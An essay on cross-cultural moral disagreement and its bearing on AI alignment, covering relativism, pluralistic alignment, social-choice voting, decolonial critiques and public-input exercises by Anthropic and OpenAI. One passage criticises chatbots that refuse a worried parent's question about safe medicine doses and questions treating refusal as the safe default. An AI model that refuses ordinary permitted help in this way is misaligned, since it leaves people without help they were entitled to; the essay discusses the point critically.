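Philosophers call a moral disagreement radical if it would persist even in ideal conditions. In the 1950s the philosopher Richard Brandt looked for one among the Hopi, a Native American people. Hopi children sometimes tied captured birds to strings and played so roughly that few of the birds survived long, and adults did not object. Brandt checked whether the Hopi thought that animals felt no pain or would be rewarded in an afterlife, but found neither belief. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had different basic attitudes to animal suffering.

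The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias found another candidate within the United States, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes in detail. They drew on research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who argue that white southerners have kept a "culture of honour", in which a man must answer an insult, with violence if necessary.

Nisbett and Cohen sent employers around the country letters from a fictitious job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version, he had killed a man who boasted of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to a fight. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief.

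The usual explanations for such a difference do not work well here. Northerners and southerners presumably agree that the applicant was insulted. The employers were judging a stranger, so self-interest doesn't explain their sympathy, and there is no evidence that southerners reason less well. But Doris and his colleagues accept that their conclusion is tentative. If southerners saw clearly how much violence the code of honour causes, they might abandon it, or they might think honour worth the violence. Critics also argue that people who have never examined their moral beliefs systematically are not yet in ideal conditions.

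Other philosophers doubt that the letters reveal a real moral disagreement, since northerners and southerners may differ only in how strongly they disapprove of the violence. They prefer the evidence from a study of rural Mayans in Chiapas, Mexico, who judged causing harm to be no worse than letting the same harm happen. Urban Mayans nearby and Western internet users thought causing it was much worse.

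A chatbot that refuses to tell a worried parent how much medicine is safe may cause harm by failing to act. A developer who treats refusal as the safe choice relies on a distinction between causing harm by acting and causing it by failing to act, which not every culture makes. In both the American and the Mexican case, people in the same country also disagreed with each other, so a target for each country would not have resolved the disagreement.

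The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objects that outsiders can't be certain what a practice means to the people who take part in it. Two groups may therefore seem to disagree when they are judging different things. She thinks this problem can't be overcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if she is right, nobody can use evidence about practices to show that cultures agree, either.

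A weaker version of her objection applies to much of the evidence on AI. Raters understand "helpful" differently, and the Chinese and American participants who disagreed about whether AI should have feelings may have imagined different machines. Most surveys record people's first answers, which can't show whether people would still disagree once they had settled what they were talking about, learned more and had time to think.

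Even a disagreement that survived all this would not prove that no answer is correct, because one side may just be wrong. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, who denied that there are moral facts, accepted that disagreement does not directly show there are none, since scientists disagree too. He argued instead that moral codes reflect ways of life, and that people approve of monogamy, for example, because they live monogamously. But moral facts could exist even if he is right about this, because a way of life could lead people towards the truth or away from it. Enoch's *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* defends the view that there are moral truths and argues that disagreement does not undermine it.

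Moral relativism, the view that moral judgments are true only relative to the standards of a group, is therefore only one response to disagreement. It also gives developers less guidance than people often assume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) points out that if relativism is correct, "people ought to be tolerant" may be true in some societies and false in others. So a relativist can't use that principle to show that every developer must respect every culture's values.

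The argument's last claim, that AI can have no common target unless some answer is correct for everyone, is also doubtful, because people who disagree about God can still agree on a speed limit. Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that even someone who discovered the true morality would have no reliable way to convince everyone else, and building it into AI would impose it on them. He concludes that the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair.

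### What societies have in common

Finding shared principles for alignment would be easy if people everywhere already held the relevant values. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies to test a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, being loyal to one's group, returning favours, being brave, showing respect, dividing things fairly and respecting property. According to *Trust and Cooperation*, the descriptions almost always mentioned these behaviours, and always as good.

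This is impressive evidence of common ground, but it has gaps. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* notes that the theory neglects disgust and purity, which may influence what people think a chatbot should say about sex or religion. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief, warns that databases of old anthropological reports can lack information and cover an unrepresentative selection of societies.

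Shared values also don't settle what to do when they conflict. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a letter recommending his unqualified cousin for a job. Family loyalty favours writing the letter, and fairness to the other applicants counts against it. Two societies could value both but give the chatbot opposite instructions. The philosopher David Wong argues that there can be more than one true morality for this reason. In his view, human needs rule out some moralities, but those that remain often share values and rank them differently. Most of the differences in the Moral Machine game were also in how strongly people held shared preferences.

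Survey data alone support neither relativism nor universalism, the view that the same moral standards apply to everyone. A relativist would have to show that a disagreement would persist under ideal conditions and that neither side was mistaken. A universalist would have to show that people who agree are right, which widespread agreement does not guarantee, since most people in many societies once accepted slavery.

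### Local values or a shared minimum

One way to avoid imposing foreign values is to align AI with the principles of each society that uses it. This already happens to some extent. Gabriel gives the example of algorithms that recommend which American prisoners to parole. Critics have judged these algorithms by American ideas of fair justice.

But an AI system that works across borders may be hard to divide in this way. Governments have tried to control the internet within their own territory, but its common technical rules still shape how everyone uses it. Local alignment could also reproduce old conflicts. If a buyer's AI and a seller's AI each insist on their own society's idea of a fair price, both can behave well by local standards and still not reach a deal.

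Aligning AI with local values also requires deciding whose values count as local. A Nigerian Catholic belongs to a country, a church and perhaps an ethnic group, and these may disagree about abortion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there is no objective way to divide the world into the groups whose moral standards count.

Developers could instead look for what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people accept for different reasons. Gabriel considers human rights the most obvious candidate. Some people support human rights because they believe life is sacred, others because they see them as part of a contract between citizens and the state, or as a proven way to reduce harm. Scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible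 AI* (2022) proposes human rights as a baseline on which designers could build for particular communities.

A minimum standard settles few questions. Rights against violence have wide support but rarely determine how a chatbot should answer. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them. For the Nigerian woman whose parents disapprove of the man she wants to marry, human rights would forbid her parents to force her into another marriage, but they would not settle whether a chatbot should encourage her to defy her parents or to make peace with them.

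An apparent consensus can also hide disagreement. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they were converging on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed on what these principles required. "Fairness" might mean only that an AI system should not be biased, or it might also cover who gains and who loses from the technology. Companies had written more of the documents than any other kind of organisation, and Africa, Central Asia and much of Latin America were underrepresented. Gabriel therefore thinks talk of a consensus on AI may be premature.

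Gabriel also considers which principles people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they would not know who they were or what they believed and so could not favour their own culture. He expects that they would choose safe AI, probably with opportunities for human control, and that they might insist on benefits for the worst-off. There is some evidence that people want control, since European American, African American and Chinese participants all considered it important. But a philosopher has to imagine what people would choose behind the veil, and the philosopher also comes from a particular culture.

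### Models that allow for several views

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to serve people with different values, rather than fitting it to one averaged set. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) defines three forms of it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to tell her dying grandfather his diagnosis, and that in her country 60% of people would tell him, 30% would let the family decide and 10% would keep it from him.

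| Form of pluralism | What the chatbot does | What somebody has to decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers from a chosen point of view | Who chooses the point of view |
| Distributional | Gives the three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time | Which population to match |

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a public considers acceptable. Under this approach, a chatbot tells the woman about options she may not have considered and leaves the decision to her. Chatbots may already do this to some extent. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an argument that chatbots' longer answers usually include a few different perspectives.

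But the range of acceptable opinions differs between countries, so people would still disagree about which answers are reasonable. Overton pluralism also works poorly for an AI agent that has to act. The agent can describe three ways to handle the grandfather's diagnosis, but it has to either send it to him or withhold it.

A steerable model responds most directly to cultural differences, and developers often steer models to fit particular cultures or people. If the woman says that her family makes such decisions together, the chatbot can help them do so. Steering by country is riskier because the model may rely on stereotypes, as one of Anthropic's early models seemed to do when asked how a Russian would answer. Steering by individual user avoids that problem but lets people steer a model towards harming others, so it needs limits that don't come from the user.

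Distributional pluralism preserves views that majority rule would remove. It suits a model that stands in for a population, such as one a researcher uses to try out a survey. It would be a strange way to give advice, because one woman in ten would be told to hide the diagnosis, whatever she herself believed. If 5% of a public supported violence against a minority, 5% of the answers from a model that matched public opinion would support it too.

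### Combining judgments by vote

People who can't agree on an answer may still agree on how to choose one. Social choice theory studies ways of combining individual judgments into a collective decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that the theory should help developers decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it.

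Training on human preferences already combines people's judgments, usually with a rule that ranks answers much as a Borda count does. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys the conditions under which current methods provably violate desirable standards for combining views. If a developer chose a rule openly, people would at least have a specific rule to object to.

No rule can satisfy everyone, though, and majority voting may not produce a winner. Suppose three regions with equal populations each rank three possible answers, and everyone within a region agrees.

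| Region | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Frank | Balanced | Cautious |
| B | Balanced | Cautious | Frank |
| C | Cautious | Frank | Balanced |

Two-thirds of people prefer a frank answer to a balanced one, two-thirds prefer a balanced answer to a cautious one, and two-thirds prefer a cautious answer to a frank one. Whichever answer the developer chooses, two-thirds of people would prefer one of the others.

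The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet four mild conditions at once. The method must work for any set of individual rankings, follow any preference that everyone shares, compare any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and not let one person dictate the result.

Gabriel takes this to mean that developers have to look for a good procedure, not a perfect one. A bigger problem is that no voting rule can determine who should have a vote. If region C had no internet access and nobody asked its people, frank would only tie with balanced, but region C would still have to live with whichever answer the developer chose.

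### Decolonial critiques

Some critics object to the starting point of these proposals. Gabriel cites *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Mohamed, Png and Isaac, among works expressing the worry that AI already allows some people to impose their values on others. In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), Varshney argues that alignment continues a colonial pattern when developers treat one morality as absolute and take it mainly from Western philosophy. He calls for three forms of openness: sharing AI models and other research products, involving society, and including kinds of knowledge that researchers have excluded. He suggests starting with Hinduism, which has a long tradition of arguing about *dharma*, or right behaviour, and of expressing it through art as well as reasoning.

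This critique identifies a weakness in the other proposals. Overlapping consensus and the veil of ignorance both come from an American philosopher who assumed that people are free and equal individuals. A public consultation can't correct for that if it only asks people to choose between options that Western researchers wrote.

But openness to many traditions doesn't tell a developer which to follow when they conflict, and many Indian Muslims and Christians would not consider Hinduism neutral. A critic who rejected every universal value would also find it hard to explain why colonial domination is wrong everywhere. A more consistent position is that domination is always wrong and that Western developers have mistaken some of their own habits for universal truths. That version of the critique is compatible with a shared minimum set of values, if people outside the West help write it.

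### When a majority supports harm

Suppose a gay man lives in a country where most people think homosexuality should be a crime, and he asks a chatbot how to meet a partner safely. The majority wants the chatbot to refuse and report him to the police.

A chatbot aligned with national opinion would report him, and one that matched the distribution of opinion would report him most of the time. Weighing how strongly people feel might not save him either. If 95% of people each gained 1 point of satisfaction from his arrest and the other 5% lost 15 points each, average satisfaction would still rise by 0.2 points (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 15). This is why many philosophers treat rights as limits on what a society may do to a person, however much the others would gain.

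Relativism gives the national majority no special authority over the man, who also belongs to other groups with other standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with a dissident who challenges the basic standards of a society. If those standards define what is right, the dissident must be wrong, but it is hard to believe that everyone who has opposed an unjust custom was wrong.

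Gabriel argues that AI may need built-in limits on oppressive practices, even widely supported ones. The country's government could object that a foreign company was overruling its citizens based on a consensus they don't share. It would be right that they don't share it, but the majority would also be imposing its values on the man, with much worse effects.

Wong proposed that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. Applied consistently, this principle protects a society from interference by outsiders and a minority from interference by its neighbours. Arguments based on the principle won't persuade someone who rejects it, so a developer who relies on it is taking a moral position and should say so.

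That position can be quite narrow, because protecting people from punishment leaves room for a great deal of moral disagreement. The chatbot can refuse to report the man and warn him accurately about the law without telling his parents that their religion is mistaken.

### When the risk crosses borders

A catastrophe caused by AI could also harm people outside the country that accepted the risk. Suppose a country with 1% of the world's population votes to accept a 1% chance of a global catastrophe in return for faster economic growth. Even if the vote is fair, 99% of the people exposed to the danger have no part in it.

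Such decisions also add up. If ten countries each run a project with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, then:

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Each public accepted a 1% risk, but all of them now face almost ten times that. If one country stopped its project, the risk would fall only to 8.6%. Misuse creates a similar problem. If models in nine countries refuse to help design a dangerous virus but a model in the tenth does not, anyone with access to the tenth model can get help.

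Local alignment therefore can't deal with these dangers, but it is unclear who should decide instead. If every country had a veto, the most fearful public would decide for the whole world, and delay would also harm people, such as those in a village without a doctor who could have used a diagnostic program. A vote of all the world's adults might let the hopeful publics of Asia and Africa expose the more worried publics of North America to these dangers.

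Part of this disagreement is about facts, and better forecasts of the likelihood of a catastrophe could narrow it. But forecasters can't tell people how much danger is worth accepting for a given benefit. Governments can't learn that from surveys of whether people feel nervous or excited about AI either, because respondents aren't asked to weigh danger against benefit.

Extinction can't be reversed, whereas people who have to wait for a useful product can usually still get it later. That is one good reason to be stricter about catastrophe than a simple average of public opinion would suggest. It supports tight, shared limits on the few uses of AI that could cause a global disaster, but not restrictions on AI tutors or diagnostic programs, where delay means lost lives or opportunities and the harm from mistakes is much more local.

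### Asking the public

Developers have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. The two organizations then trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Because only Americans took part, the exercise could not show whether people elsewhere would have written different rules.

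For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and were originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, so the other 18 countries averaged fewer than 40 participants each. Everyone had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

Each participant ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 requests for which the best answer was debatable. An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The participants did not read the Model Spec, but their rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The rankings differed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy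 theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with an AI model's reading of the rules, not with the rules themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. An average can also hide regional differences. If Americans had agreed 90% of the time and everyone else 75%, the overall figure would still have been 80%.

OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposals, partly with the help of AI. The company adopted some, deferred others and rejected some on principle or because they were impractical. It was less willing to change its most basic rules, partly because participants gave their preferences on particular requests without necessarily considering wider dangers such as mass political manipulation.

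The exercise focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements, including cultural ones, for later research. OpenAI decided what to do with the participants' advice and did not check its final proposals with them.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in ways to collect public feedback. The Global Dialogues have reached people in 70 countries, but developers are free to ignore the results.

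### Consent, accuracy or justice

A developer needs to know why it wants a wider range of people before recruiting them, because each reason calls for a different sample. It may want the consent of the people its rules affect, more accurate judgments about what the rules should be, or justice for people who would otherwise lose out.

| Reason | Whom to ask | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Everyone affected, or representatives they have chosen | They endorse the actual rules |
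| Accuracy | People with different knowledge and different blind spots | The rules withstand their criticism |
| Justice | People with the most to lose, in more than their share of the population | The rules protect them even if others outvote them |

Gabriel distinguishes between showing that a principle is justified and showing that people have endorsed it. Voting can give a rule a legitimacy that good arguments alone can't. But the people in a sample can't consent for everyone outside it. OpenAI's participants couldn't even consent for themselves, because they saw neither the Model Spec nor the proposed changes.

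Accuracy matters if some answers about how AI should behave are better than others. If each of 101 people has an independent 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Adding people who share a prejudice therefore makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

A sample chosen for accuracy needs people who might notice what the others have missed, such as a rural Mayan who sees little moral difference between causing harm and allowing it. It does not have to mirror the world's population. Some philosophers also argue that we should become less confident when someone as well informed and thoughtful as we are disagrees with us. If they are right, a developer can learn from even one such critic abroad.

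If the aim is justice, even a perfectly proportional sample can fail. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members in a sample of 1,000, too few to show how its members differ or to win a vote. In the gay man's country, asking more citizens at random would only measure the majority's hostility more precisely. The developer would have to recruit extra members of such minorities and might let them block rules that would expose them to serious harm.

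OpenAI's group was best suited to the goal of accuracy, because its members came from many countries and were asked to explain their choices. It was less suited to consent, because a third of the participants came from the United States, which has only about 4% of the world's population. Participants also had to read English, which was probably a greater obstacle to justice than the overrepresentation of Americans, because it excluded many of the people AI developers already serve worst.
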